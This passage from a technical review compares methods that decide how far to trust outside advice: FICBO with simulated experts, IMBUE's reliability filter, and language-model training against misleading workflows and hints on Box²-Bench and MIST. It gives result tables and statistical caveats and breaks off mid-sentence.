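Trained networks come close to this ideal in simpler settings. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) found that trained agents behaved like Bayes-optimal ones on prediction and bandit tasks and had a similar computational structure. Hülskamp and colleagues found only a small gap between a network's predictions and a Bayesian reference that they computed by lengthy simulation.

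They also found that some error persists in situations that are rare in the training distribution, even in larger models, and that training doesn't constrain the network on tasks the training distribution cannot produce, so it may generalise well or badly to them. For FICBO, that would mean judging common kinds of simulated experts well and rare ones less reliably, with no guarantee for kinds the simulation cannot produce.

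### The wing task

Blumer and colleagues ran the wing search with two experts, the lift-only expert and a smaller version of NeuralFoil. The smaller version predicts the lift-to-drag ratio itself, but slightly less accurately than the large version that supplies the "true" values. They repeated each search 100 times, each time with a new pool of wings, starting wing and measurement noise, and gave all methods the same pools and starting wings.

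The table shows the mean cumulative regret over 30 tests, with the standard deviation across the 100 searches. The regret is normalised, so the numbers are useful only for comparing methods. πBO is an existing method that multiplies an acquisition function by a factor based on the expert's ratings and reduces the expert's influence on a fixed schedule. Its two versions use expected improvement (EI) and the upper confidence bound (UCB) as the acquisition function.

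| Method | Small-NeuralFoil expert | Lift-only expert |
|---|---|---|
| FICBO, mixture prior | 0.02 ± 0.07 | 3.6 ± 2.4 |
| FICBO, additive prior | 0.01 ± 0.06 | 4.3 ± 2.8 |
| πBO with EI | 0.10 ± 0.39 | 7.8 ± 2.5 |
| πBO with UCB | 0.11 ± 0.42 | 8.2 ± 2.8 |
| Always following the expert | 0.02 ± 0.08 | 24.2 ± 5.5 |
| Random choice | 12.7 ± 7.5 | 12.7 ± 7.5 |

Following the lift-only expert produces almost twice the regret of choosing at random. Under the mixture prior, FICBO avoided about 85% of that regret, with no loss in performance when the expert was good. It therefore relied on the expert selectively. A policy that had learned only to discount expert feedback would have done worse in the first column.

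The standard deviations measure how much individual searches vary. The average of 100 searches has a standard error a tenth as large, so FICBO's lead of about four points over πBO is far too big to be explained by which wings happened to be drawn. The gap between the two versions of FICBO is 0.7, with a standard error of nearly 0.4, so the wing task doesn't establish which prior is better.

The table of final regrets for this task does not include an optimiser that ignores the expert, so it does not show whether FICBO benefited from the lift ratings, which are good advice at small angles, or only avoided being harmed by them.

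To see how the policy used the ratings, Blumer and colleagues compared the policy's five highest-scoring wings with the expert's five highest-rated wings at every step. In a pool of 300, two random sets of five would share a wing less than a tenth of the time. With the small-NeuralFoil expert, the overlap stayed close to complete for the whole search. With the lift-only expert, the sets overlapped somewhat at the start, but the overlap dropped sharply within a few tests.

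The collapse is expected if the policy weighs ratings against measurements. Continued agreement with a good expert is weaker evidence, because any method that finds the best wings will end up agreeing with an expert who ranks them highest. The early agreement is stronger evidence, because the policy has measured only one wing by then and can hardly have found the others without the ratings.

### Benchmark functions and a half-blind expert

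A second set of tests used 13 standard functions for comparing optimisers, including a simple bowl and surfaces with many false peaks. Both versions of the simulated expert use only the last input. The "marginal" expert reports the average of the objective over all values of the other inputs. The "XGBoost" expert's ratings come from ten shallow decision trees fitted to a small sample that includes 50 random points, so they contain the errors of a crude model as well as those caused by missing information.

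| Method | Marginal expert | XGBoost expert |
|---|---|---|
| FICBO, mixture prior | 2.5 ± 3.0 | 4.3 ± 4.6 |
| FICBO, additive prior | 3.3 ± 3.3 | 5.2 ± 4.7 |
| Always following the expert | 3.7 ± 4.4 | 7.8 ± 6.2 |
| πBO with UCB | 5.0 ± 4.8 | 6.2 ± 5.4 |
| Rating as an ordinary input | 6.0 ± 4.8 | 7.1 ± 5.5 |
| No expert | 8.5 ± 5.9 | 8.5 ± 5.9 |
| Random choice | 12.2 ± 6.8 | 12.9 ± 6.8 |

The spreads are about as large as the means. They probably reflect both differences in difficulty between the functions and chance variation within each one.

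The marginal expert's advice is very good, since following it blindly beats every method except FICBO. That column therefore mostly tests whether a policy can exploit useful advice. The XGBoost column is a harder test, and there FICBO's lead over blind obedience grows from about 1 point to more than 3 under the mixture prior.

The "ordinary input" row comes from a network that received the rating as one more property of the candidate and never trained on simulated experts. It improved on the "no expert" row, but by much less than FICBO did. Part of the improvement over "no expert" arises because the optimiser receives only the first two inputs, so on functions with three inputs, the expert is its only source of information about the third.

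Blumer and colleagues also tried several methods that build a new statistical model of the expert for each task. One method, which fits separate Gaussian processes to the ratings and the measurements and weights them by how well each one ranks the candidates measured so far, scored 5.7 and 6.8. Of the other methods, the one that did best on the marginal test estimates how noisy each rating is. It scored 4.8 and 8.2. All of these methods took considerably more computation than FICBO during the search.

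The policy head isn't essential to these results. When Blumer and colleagues replaced it with a combination of the prediction head, a standard acquisition function and πBO's reweighting, regret with the marginal expert rose only from 2.5 to 2.7 or 2.8, depending on the acquisition function. With the XGBoost expert, it rose from 4.3 to 4.9. Most of the advantage seems to come from what the shared layers learned from the simulated experts, and less from training a policy to choose samples.

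### Which parts of the training matter?

Blumer and colleagues retrained the policy with parts of the feedback prior removed and reran the wing task. The removals made little difference with the small-NeuralFoil expert, where no variant's mean regret exceeded 0.04, but a large difference with the lift-only expert.

For the additive prior, four of the variants cover every combination of whether the generator applied the bias operators and whether it passed the signal through a fitted model.

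| Additive prior, lift-only expert | No bias operators | With bias operators |
|---|---|---|
| Signal used directly | 7.0 ± 3.5 | 5.2 ± 3.0 |
| Signal passed through a fitted model | 5.0 ± 2.5 | 4.3 ± 2.8 |

With a direct signal, the bias operators lower regret by 1.8, which is about four standard errors. With a fitted model, they lower it by only 0.7, with a standard error of nearly 0.4, so the true effect could be between about zero and 1.4. The operators and the fitted model look like partial substitutes. A model fitted to patchy data makes smooth, regional errors of its own, so the policy receives flawed ratings even without the operators.

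No single operator clearly mattered more than the others. With a direct signal, regret was 5.2 with the full set of operators, 5.7 without catastrophic failures, and 5.9 without constant shifts. Both increases could be due to chance.

The most instructive variant changed what the expert has information about. The generator started from the true objective instead of the expert's own part of it, then applied the same bias operators. Regret with the lift-only expert rose from 5.2 to 24.6 ± 5.3, no better than the 24.2 from following the expert blindly.

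This result shows that training on corrupted ratings has limits. The failed policy trained with noise, shifts, bumps and the occasional useless expert, but these errors were added to ratings that otherwise covered the whole objective. In more than half of the episodes, the ratings matched the objective with at most slight noise, so checking the expert would rarely have helped. The policy needed practice with experts who rated part of the objective accurately but left out the rest.

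The mixture prior seems at first to contradict this. Its experts are already wrong about which factors matter, yet removing the bias operators raised regret from 3.6 to 10.4 ± 6.1, more than either version of πBO. The effect may be this large because, unlike the additive prior, the mixture prior has no fitted model to supply other errors, and its operators include the knowledge-centre noise that affects every expert. Without the operators, every rating is a noise-free sum of smooth functions. The experiment removed all the operators together, so it can't show which ones mattered.

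With a spread of 6.1, searches using this policy must have varied widely, from fairly good to about as bad as following the expert. Someone who runs a single search would care about this variation as much as about the average.

All these comparisons are limited because the 100 repeats use new wings and new noise but don't retrain the network. Hülskamp and colleagues found that networks trained separately on the same distribution still disagree, particularly in rare situations, and they expect the disagreement to grow on tasks outside that distribution. A retrained FICBO could therefore score somewhat differently with the lift-only expert. A gap of 0.7 between two networks might come only from this variation between training runs. A gap of 19 is much harder to explain that way, and a gap of 7 probably also reflects a real effect. The wing task also covers only one objective and one misleading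 expert.

### Where it fails, or gains nothing

Blumer and colleagues built their hardest test from the Branin function, a standard problem with two inputs where the goal is to find the lowest point. The function is the sum of a squared term, a cosine term and a constant. The expert reports the same function with the squared term multiplied by 0.5 − ρ. At ρ = 0, the squared term has half its proper weight and the advice is good. At ρ = 0.5 the term vanishes, and at ρ = 0.75 it has the wrong sign, so the expert favours places where the squared term is large, which are usually bad.

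With ρ = 0, all the methods that use the ratings benefited strongly, and with ρ = 0.5, FICBO was still competitive. With ρ = 0.75, the ratings steered the methods that rely heavily on them towards the wrong regions. Blumer and colleagues describe this smooth but misranked expert as a difficult case that seems to lie outside the feedback prior. A likely reason is that both priors use positive weights, so reversed experts appeared in FICBO's training only by chance, and it had few examples from which to learn to invert ratings.

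The mixture prior had lower average regret than the additive prior on the benchmark functions and with the lift-only expert, but the additive prior was more robust on the reactor task, where the expert reports how much of A has reacted instead of the yield of B. A user can't tell from these results which prior is safer for a new problem.

The policy's top five candidates on this task had almost no overlap with the expert's from the beginning. Blumer and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy largely avoids the expert's advice, but the chemistry could also explain the low overlap. With the reaction constants they list, more than 99% of A has reacted and almost no B is left in over four-fifths of the design space. The expert gives all those settings practically the same top rating, so its choice of top five is close to arbitrary, and even a policy that relied on the expert would rarely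 pick the same ones.

In the fake-peak test, Blumer and colleagues took the marginal expert's ratings and added a tall bump at a random place unrelated to the objective. The bump was 10% higher than the best outcome in the sample, so the expert usually favoured a false region. FICBO and πBO had very similar results, with slightly better final solutions for FICBO. πBO's fixed schedule handles this error well because the expert's influence fades whether or not the policy detects the bump. FICBO trained on similar local distortions, but they occurred in only 15% of episodes and were at most 1 unit high. Most of the fake peaks were probably taller.

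Blumer and colleagues offer a partial check of whether an expert resembles those in the feedback prior. They sort a task's candidates by rating into 20 groups, calculate the average error and the average absolute error in each group, and plot tasks with similar error profiles close together. The small-NeuralFoil expert lands near the most accurate simulated experts, while the lift-only and reactor experts land elsewhere. But the calculation requires the true value of every candidate, so a user can't check an expert in advance and can only use the plot to explain a result afterward. The simulated experts on the plot also lack the bias operators, so an expert far from them could still be within the full prior.

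The policy was trained on searches of 10 to 20 trials but still worked over 30, and raising the measurement noise to ten times the training level did no obvious harm. The number of inputs is a more serious restriction. Blumer and colleagues trained models for one, two and three inputs, and they leave open whether the approach works in larger spaces, where 30 measurements would cover much less of the space and give the policy fewer chances to detect a regional error.

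FICBO also needs a rating for every candidate before the search begins. A fast simulator can provide these easily, but a person would have to rate 300 wings. A surrogate fitted to a few of the person's ratings could fill in the rest, though it would add its own errors. The expert's ratings also stay the same throughout a task. An engineer who watched three steep wings fail would probably start recommending shallower ones, but FICBO never trained with an expert who learns from the results.

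## Does it help to filter out unreliable information explicitly?

FICBO's network implicitly determines how much weight to give an expert's feedback. IMBUE, the experimental design policy from Zhao and colleagues, instead has a separate reliability filter. The filter scores each piece of outside information, such as a user's belief or an earlier participant's data, against the measurements so far and removes the pieces with low scores. Zhao and colleagues also trained a version without the filter, so their results show how much the filter adds.

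### Appending outside data to the history

Their main test is a preference task called CES, after the "constant elasticity of substitution" model in economics. In each of ten rounds, a simulated respondent compares two baskets that contain different amounts of three goods. The respondent's utility for a basket with amounts z₁, z₂ and z₃ is

U = (w₁z₁^χ + w₂z₂^χ + w₃z₃^χ)^(1/χ),

where the weights w say how much the respondent values each good and χ says how readily they would swap one for another. The policy has to learn these four numbers and a fifth, which sets how strongly a difference in utility affects the answer.

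The score is a lower bound on the information gained:

E[ log( p(answers | θ₀) / average of p(answers | θₙ) ) ].

θ₀ denotes the true preferences, and the average covers θ₀ and ten million other sets of preferences drawn from the prior. A score of 13.4 means the answers are typically about 660,000 times as probable under the true preferences as under that average. The formula contains only the current respondent's answers, so outside data can raise the score only by leading to better questions.

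The simplest way to give a trained policy data from earlier participants is to append their questions and answers to the history. Zhao and colleagues tried this with three existing policies: Foster and colleagues' Deep Adaptive Design (DAD); RL-BOED, which trains a similar network by reinforcement learning; and ALINE, the transformer on which IMBUE is built. "Relevant" participants have preferences close to the current respondent's, while "irrelevant" ones have preferences drawn independently. Each score is an average over 2,000 simulated experiments, with a 95% confidence interval of at most ±0.24.

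| Policy | No outside data | 1 relevant | 1 irrelevant | 5 relevant | 5 irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALINE, data appended | 13.37 | 13.27 | 11.10 | 13.07 | 10.16 |
| DAD, data appended | 11.52 | 7.38 | 7.37 | 5.16 | 5.40 |
| RL-BOED, data appended | 14.34 | 4.54 | 4.74 | 2.56 | 2.84 |
| IMBUE | 13.46 | 13.63 | 13.42 | 13.93 | 13.14 |

With data from even one earlier participant, DAD and RL-BOED both score below random questions, which score 9.05, and relevant data does no better than irrelevant data. The content of the data can't explain this, so the cause must be the unfamiliar input. In a ten-round experiment, a policy normally has between zero and nine answers in its history when it chooses a question. With one earlier participant appended, it has between 10 and 19, so every input is longer than any it was trained to respond to. In *Step-DAD*, Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues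 (2025) describe a fully amortised policy as in effect a regression from all possible histories to designs, which can go wrong wherever the simulated histories were sparse.

Content matters much more for ALINE. Five irrelevant participants lower its score by 3.21 points, or a roughly 25-fold drop in the probability ratio. Five relevant ones lower it by 0.30, although their data should help. The unfamiliar length may again be the cause, or the small differences between the earlier participants and the current one may mislead ALINE, since it treats all the answers as coming from the same person.

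### Keeping outside information separate

IMBUE encodes outside data with a small separate transformer instead of putting it in the history. The transformer compresses each earlier participant's ten questions and answers into one token of 32 numbers, so five participants add five tokens rather than 50 history entries, and each person's answers stay together.

A user's belief about a parameter enters as a histogram with 100 bins. Another small network turns the histogram into a token and adds a learned code for that parameter. IMBUE uses the same code when it estimates the parameter, which links the belief to the estimate. Because each parameter has its own histogram, the user can't express beliefs about how parameters are related. For example, a user who is sure that two hidden sources are close together, but has no idea where they are, can't enter that belief.

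Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, use a similar interface for prediction. They train a transformer on sequences in which 20 earlier datasets precede the current one, with a marker before each dataset. On linear regression problems like those in training, its predictions nearly matched those of an explicit Bayesian calculation given the same data. However, all the earlier datasets came from the same population as the current one, so the network never needed to reject any of them.

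### The reliability score

After every answer, the filter computes a score for each outside token e:

α = σ( f(e; H) ).

The network f compares the token with the current history H by cross-attention, which gives more weight to the history entries most related to the token. The function σ maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. If the score is 0.5 or less, the filter hides the token from the rest of IMBUE for that round. The token can return later if further answers raise its score.

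Training the filter requires labels that say which tokens are reliable. In a simulation, the program knows the current respondent's true parameters and can compute the labels from them. A histogram counts as reliable for a parameter if it gives the bin containing the true value more than 1% probability, which is what a flat histogram would give. For an earlier participant, the label depends on

r = exp( −κ Σ d² ),

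where each d is the difference between the two people on one parameter, as a fraction of that parameter's range. The participant counts as reliable if r is above 0.5. In the CES task κ is 5. An earlier participant who differs by 10% of the range on all five parameters has r = 0.78 and counts as reliable, while one who differs by 20% on all five has r = 0.37 and does not.

Nobody knows the true parameters at deployment, so the filter has to rely on what it learned from the simulation. It learns only from these labels and not from the reward for good questions, so it learns to recognise similar people, which isn't quite the same as recognising useful data. A participant whose preferences were reliably the opposite of the respondent's would be as informative as an inverted expert, but the labels would mark their data for removal.

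Zhao and colleagues gave each earlier participant a 70% chance of being relevant. A relevant participant's parameters are the current respondent's plus random errors with a standard deviation of 10% of each parameter's range. The number of earlier participants varies from zero to five. The histograms are flat in 20% of training experiments and bell curves in the rest. Each bell curve has a 70% chance of being well calibrated. Otherwise, it misses the true value, usually by 30% to 50% of the range.

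This mixture determines how much the policy relies on the beliefs it is given. When Zhao and colleagues raised the share of well-calibrated beliefs in training, the policy did better with accurate beliefs and worse with misleading ones.

### How much does each part contribute?

The next table shows IMBUE built up in stages. "Mixed training" is ALINE retrained on the 70/30 mixture, with the outside data still appended to its history. "Biased" participants are partly right and partly wrong, in a way that did not appear in any of the networks' training.

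| Version | No outside data | 5 relevant | 5 biased | 5 irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALINE, data appended | 13.37 | 13.07 | 11.26 | 10.16 |
| With mixed training | 13.19 | 13.52 | 12.72 | 12.23 |
| With separate tokens as well | 13.39 | 13.99 | 13.10 | 12.97 |
| With the filter as well (IMBUE) | 13.46 | 13.93 | 13.23 | 13.14 |

With irrelevant data, mixed training accounts for 2.07 points of the 2.98-point improvement (about 70%), the tokens for 0.74, and the filter for 0.17.

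That last step is too small to establish from these scores. The two confidence intervals are 12.97 ± 0.16 and 13.14 ± 0.16. If the two sets of experiments are independent, the interval for the difference runs from about −0.06 to 0.40, which includes zero.

Other comparisons in the same task show differences of this size that filtering did not cause. With no outside data, the version with the filter scores 0.07 higher than the version without it, although the filter has nothing to remove. In each round, the policy chooses from 2,000 candidate questions. When Zhao and colleagues spread these evenly instead of drawing them at random, IMBUE's score with five irrelevant participants rose from 13.14 to 13.37.

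Other results give better evidence for the filter. Its advantage in the CES task is largest in the middle of the experiment and grows with the number of irrelevant participants, as expected if it works. With relevant participants it makes no clear difference, so it doesn't seem to discard much useful data. It also adds only about 9,000 parameters and one millisecond per question.

A simpler form of filtering had a larger effect on a weaker network. Zhao and colleagues estimated a single set of preferences for each earlier participant, then gave the mixed-training version of ALINE data from only the two participants whose preferences best explained the current answers. The score with irrelevant data rose from 12.23 to 12.69, but the score with relevant data fell from 13.52 to 13.29. This method always keeps two participants, even when all five are useful or none is. How much an explicit filter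 helps seems to depend on how well the network handles irrelevant data without one.

### Tasks where the filter matters more, and less

The filter had a clearer effect on a psychometric task. A simulated participant says whether they noticed a stimulus of intensity x, and the policy chooses 30 intensities in turn. The probability of a "yes" is

P(yes) = g + (1 − g − l) · F((x − a) / b), with F(z) = 1 − exp(−10^z).

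The goal is to estimate the threshold a and the slope b. The guess rate g allows for participants who say yes without noticing anything, and the lapse rate l for those who miss an obvious stimulus. Unlike in the CES task, the score is the error in the estimates, so data from similar people can improve the estimates directly as well as guide the choice of stimuli.

With data from five relevant participants, IMBUE had a lower error from the second stimulus onward than ALINE and two standard methods, QUEST+ and Psi-marginal, none of which used outside data. The gap narrowed towards the end, once the current participant had given many answers. With data from five irrelevant participants, IMBUE's error stayed close to that of the other three methods and was lower than that of the version without the filter. The filter's advantage lasted longer and grew as the number of irrelevant participants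 increased.

The filter made almost no difference when the user supplied prior beliefs. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a task in which the policy takes 20 noisy measurements to locate two hidden sources in a square. The user expresses these beliefs as one histogram for each of the sources' four coordinates. The versions with and without the filter scored practically the same whether the beliefs were accurate and confident, accurate but vague, flat or wrong.

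Yet the filter did learn to tell these cases apart, with scores that settled near 1 for confident, accurate beliefs and fell towards 0 for wrong ones as measurements came in. The rest of the network had probably learned from the training mixture to discount a histogram that conflicts with the measurements, which would leave little for the filter to do. In this task, the filter is mainly useful for showing users whether their beliefs fit the data.

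The beliefs themselves had a substantial effect on IMBUE's information score:

| Beliefs supplied | After 2 measurements | After 5 | After 11 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and accurate | 2.26 | 5.77 | 10.49 | 13.03 |
| Flat | 1.72 | 4.25 | 9.10 | 12.83 |
| Confident and wrong | 1.56 | 3.90 | 8.43 | 12.61 |

After 11 measurements, the policy scores 1.39 points higher with accurate beliefs than with flat ones, and 0.67 points lower with wrong beliefs. So IMBUE limits the harm from wrong beliefs but doesn't eliminate it. The scores later converge partly because the measure can't exceed the logarithm of the number of comparison samples, which is about 13.8 for the million used in this task.

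### The first few rounds

Outside information is most valuable at the start of an experiment, when the filter has the least to check it against. IMBUE therefore excludes all outside tokens until it has the answer to its first question. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter is still less reliable for the next few rounds.

With five earlier participants in the CES task, the average scores after two answers were 0.82 for relevant participants and 0.48 for irrelevant ones. By the tenth answer they were 0.91 and 0.25. Since 0.48 is just below the cut-off, the filter was probably still keeping many irrelevant participants after two answers. The training mixture encourages this because about 70% of earlier participants in training were reliable, so a filter with hardly any evidence should give a score of about 0.7 and keep the token.

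Hvarfner, Daulton and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, show how hard the underlying problem is. They study multi-task Gaussian processes, which model an earlier search and the current one together and estimate the correlation ρ between them. Even if both searches tested the same N points, the variance of the estimated correlation is at least

(1 − ρ²)² / (N(1 + ρ²)).

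If the earlier search is unrelated and the two searches share eight points, this gives a standard deviation of at least 0.35, so an estimate of 0.3 could easily come from a useless search. The estimate is even less certain if the two searches tested different points.

In one of their experiments, the true correlation was 0.80, with eight points from each search. The average estimate over ten runs was only 0.11, and in seven of the runs at least one estimated correlation had the wrong sign. When all eight new tests repeated points from the earlier search, the average estimate rose to 0.62 and only one run had a wrong sign. But repeating points explores less of the space, and it didn't consistently improve the optimisation.

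Hvarfner and colleagues also recommend ruling out negative correlations, arguing that nobody would knowingly include data from a search with opposite results. This prevents the wrong-sign errors, but it also prevents learning from a source that is reliably wrong. In their tests on standard functions, the textbook multi-task model usually did worse than a model without the earlier data, even though the earlier function was just the current one rescaled and shifted.

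IMBUE's filter is trained to distinguish two kinds of participant that the simulation defines in advance, which is easier than estimating an arbitrary correlation. In another test, IMBUE learned a one-dimensional function with the help of five earlier datasets. As Zhao and colleagues replaced relevant datasets with irrelevant ones, IMBUE's final error stayed about the same, while the errors of a multi-task Gaussian process and of ALINE with appended data grew. The comparison didn't include IMBUE without its filter, so we can't tell how much of the robustness came from the filter.

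*Robust Multi-task Modeling for Bayesian Optimization via In-Context Learning* (Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses pretraining to avoid the weaknesses of multi-task Gaussian processes. Its network models the data from all tasks jointly, and the paper reports that the network is robust to negative transfer on synthetic problems and on real ones such as tuning the settings of machine learning models. However, Hvarfner and colleagues remark that pretrained Gaussian processes move the question of how tasks are related to the training stage, and the answer then depends on which tasks the training includes.

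### Information unlike that in training

Zhao and colleagues tested IMBUE, without retraining, on three kinds of outside information that its training had not included.

The first was the biased participants in the table above, all five of whom resembled the current respondent except that some of their parameters were shifted in the same way by 30% of the range. IMBUE scored 13.23, compared with 13.46 without outside data and 11.26 for ALINE with the data appended. The filter gave these participants an average score of 0.62 after ten answers, so it probably kept many of them. The label formula gives a participant with one shifted parameter an r of about 0.5, which is the boundary between reliable and unreliable. Either decision about such a participant is a compromise, because the filter has to keep or drop all of their data.

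In the second test, the earlier participants' answers were much noisier than in training, with occasional extreme values. This did no visible harm. The score was 14.00 with relevant participants and 13.32 with irrelevant ones.

The third test used beliefs that gave the true location zero probability, an error from which strict Bayesian updating could never recover. IMBUE did recover, with final scores of 12.56 and 12.77 for two versions of the error, compared with 12.83 for flat beliefs. It treats the histogram as one more input and doesn't multiply it into a posterior, so a zero doesn't permanently rule out a location.

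All three tests stay within the same experiments and the same kinds of question. An experimenter whose real participants differ from the simulated ones in other ways could instead update the policy during the experiment. Hedman and colleagues do this by pausing after some number of answers, fitting a posterior to the data so far and training the policy further for the remaining questions. This requires computing time and a working simulator during the experiment. The update also relies on the original statistical model, so it can adapt to surprising answers but can't fully correct a wrong model.

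### A better policy with no outside data

RL-BOED scored highest in the CES task, at 14.34, without any outside data. IMBUE scored 13.93 with data from five relevant participants. An experimenter who could choose between the two would therefore get more informative questions from RL-BOED, even with good data from earlier participants available.

Part of the gap may arise because IMBUE must choose from a pool of candidate questions, whereas RL-BOED can choose any question. But when IMBUE had no outside data, quadrupling the pool to 8,000 candidates raised its score only from 13.46 to 13.58. The ranking also depends on the task, since ALINE did better than RL-BOED at locating hidden sources. Zhao and colleagues built their tokens and filter only on ALINE, so it is unknown whether RL-BOED would keep its lead if it were trained to use outside data the same way.

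## Can language models and robots learn to resist bad advice without ignoring good advice?

Unlike FICBO and IMBUE, a language model answering a question usually has no measurements to check advice against. If its prompt contains a plan, a hint or someone else's partial solution, it can test that advice only by working on the problem itself. A model that ignores all advice will look robust in any test that includes only bad advice, so a fair test has to include good advice too.

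### A plan that is sound, wrong, or goes wrong halfway

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, built such a test, Box²-Bench. It gives a model the same task under five conditions that differ only in the workflow, a plan of up to eight steps in plain language:

- no workflow
- a good workflow, with eight useful steps
- a bad workflow, whose first four steps say little, whose fifth contains an error and whose last three build on that error
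- a partial workflow, which stops after the first four good steps
- a mixed workflow, which starts with the four good steps and continues with the last four bad ones.

One language model wrote the workflows, and another checked that the bad ones were plausible and that none gave away the answer. Every model under test then received the same text.

The problem in one case study is to count the rearrangements of six objects whose order divides 6. The order is the number of times you must repeat a rearrangement before everything is back in place. The right answer is 396. Halfway through, the mixed workflow replaces "divides 6" with "equals 6", which would give 240. In the example shown, the base model detected the discrepancy but followed the faulty step anyway. It got only 1 of 16 attempts right.

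The table shows how many percentage points the good and bad workflows added to each model's score, compared with no workflow.

| Task | Gemini 3.7 Flash: good / bad | DeepSeek V4 Flash: good / bad | GLM 5.2: good / bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6.7 / −43.3 | +3.3 / −10.0 | 0.0 / −40.0 |
| Software engineering | −6.7 / −10.0 | +10.0 / −13.3 | 0.0 / −3.3 |
| Web search | 0.0 / −10.0 | +3.3 / −10.0 | +3.3 / −3.3 |
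| Tool use | +5.9 / −8.8 | +13.7 / −12.0 | +16.8 / −2.3 |

Bad workflows lowered the score in all 12 cases, and good ones raised it in 8. Each type of task has only 30 problems, so one problem shifts the score by 3.3 points, and most individual results are weak evidence. The consistent direction is better evidence, although the 12 cases aren't independent because the three models worked on the same problems with the same workflows. The two drops of 40 points or more in mathematics represent 12 and 13 problems and are hard to attribute to chance.

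Mixed workflows did worse than partial ones in 10 of the 12 cases. Wang and colleagues attribute this to inertia, meaning that models keep relying on a workflow because it was useful at first. But the models seem to follow faulty steps whether or not the earlier steps were useful, and this simpler explanation also fits the numbers. The last four steps of the bad and mixed workflows are identical, so we can compare the harm they do after a useful start and after an uninformative one. Averaged over the 12 cases, the mixed workflow scores 9.9 points below the partial one, while the bad workflow scores 13.9 points below no workflow. The same faulty steps therefore did somewhat less harm after a useful start.

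Larger models weren't safer in the range that Wang and colleagues tested. On the 30 problems of AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition, a bad workflow lowered the score of Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter version by 26.7 points and that of the 4-billion version by 20.0. The 0.6-billion version gained 3.3 points, perhaps because it solves few of these problems and its score has little room to fall. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the smallest model lost 5.6 points and the largest lost 11.4.

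### What a model learns from bad plans alone

Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B to withstand bad workflows. They collected correct solutions to about 2,000 other mathematics problems from the larger Qwen3-8B and had a third model write a misleading workflow for each problem. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model saw a problem with its bad workflow and learned to reproduce the correct solution. The loss was

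L = −E[ log π(correct solution | problem, bad workflow) ].

The second stage was reinforcement learning on 111 of these problems, again with bad workflows only. The model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and each attempt earns a reward R of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), turns the rewards into an advantage,

A = (R − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group,

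and makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable. Good workflows appeared only in the final test on AIME 2026.

| Qwen3-4B on AIME 2026 | No workflow | Good | Bad | Partial | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.7 | 80.0 | 46.7 | 81.1 | 66.7 |
| After fine-tuning | 73.3 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 74.4 | 70.0 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 73.3 | 80.0 | 56.7 | 73.3 | 74.4 |

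Before fine-tuning, a bad workflow lowered the score by 20.0 points and a good one raised it by 13.3. After fine-tuning, a bad workflow lowered it by only 6.7 points, but a good one also lowered it, by 3.3. Reinforcement learning restored part of the gain from good workflows, to 6.7 points, but the loss from bad ones rose again, to 16.7.

The loss explains why fine-tuning could go wrong in this way. One policy might check each step of a workflow and use the correct ones, while another ignores the workflow and solves the problem from scratch. Given a bad workflow, both produce the same correct solution with the same probability, so they have the same loss. They differ only when the workflow is good, and the loss includes no such cases. Training can therefore produce either policy, and ignoring a workflow is probably easier to learn than checking it.

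Like fine-tuning, the reinforcement-learning stage used only bad workflows, so it did not specifically reward the model for using good ones. The model started using good workflows again anyway, possibly because this stage accepted any route to the right answer, including one that started from the workflow's harmless early steps. Fine-tuning had required a solution written without reference to the workflow.

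With only 30 problems, these percentages represent very few answers. Fine-tuning raised the number of problems solved despite a bad workflow from 14 to 20. If the model gained six problems and lost none, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 3% of the time. The fall from 24 to 21 with good workflows is much weaker evidence, because chance would produce a difference of that size at least a quarter of the time. Over both stages, the penalty for bad workflows shrank from six problems to five. The model solved three more problems with a bad workflow than before training, but it also solved two more without any workflow, which may be because it learned from a larger model's solutions.

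The WebShop experiment used 500 tasks and gives a clearer picture of the fine-tuning stage.

| Qwen3.5-9B in WebShop | No workflow | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.2 | 35.6 | 15.4 |
| After fine-tuning | 30.8 | 33.6 | 30.2 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 32.0 | 34.8 | 30.8 |

Before training, the model scored 20.2 points higher with a good workflow than with a bad one. The difference was 3.4 points after fine-tuning and 4.0 after reinforcement learning. The trained model mostly ignores workflows. This does little harm here because the model has become better at shopping unaided and scores almost as high with a good workflow as it did before training.

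Wang and colleagues also tried a reward that subtracts the model's average success on the same task without a workflow. This average is the same for every attempt at a given task, so it is only a baseline, and subtracting it made no consistent difference to the results.

Fine-tuning changed the models' behavior only slightly when the advice took another form. In one test, a model received a short note with a claim from a stored archive and could search the archive to check it. When the notes were false, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers from 10.0% (9 of 90) to 14.4% (13 of 90). The same model got 28.9% right with no note, so false notes still misled it badly. Whenever the model answered correctly despite a false note, it had searched the archive.

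### Adding good, irrelevant and missing hints to the training

An obvious fix is to train on good advice as well as bad. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, do this with hints instead of workflows. Their benchmark, MIST, has 1,000 questions, each in four versions, with no hint, a hint towards a plausible wrong answer, a hint towards the right answer, or related text that doesn't bear on the answer. The hints take forms such as an answer key, a search result, a lecture note or a user's opinion.

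The main measure, SC2W, is the share of questions a model answers correctly without a hint but gets wrong with a misleading one. It was 10.5% for GPT-5.5, 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 12.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures include answers that any change to the prompt would have made wrong, so they should be compared with a baseline above zero, especially for weak models, whose answers are unstable anyway.

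The source of the hint mattered greatly. Official-looking answer keys overturned 60.9% of Qwen3-4B's correct answers, while users' stated beliefs overturned 14.3%. For GPT-5.5, retrieved documents were the most harmful source, overturning 25.5% of correct answers, while users' beliefs overturned none.

The training method, SCOPE, starts from questions that the model answers correctly by itself but gets wrong after a misleading hint. Each yields a pair of the model's own answers, a correct one r⁺ and a misled one r⁻. SCOPE then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model. For a prompt z, the loss is

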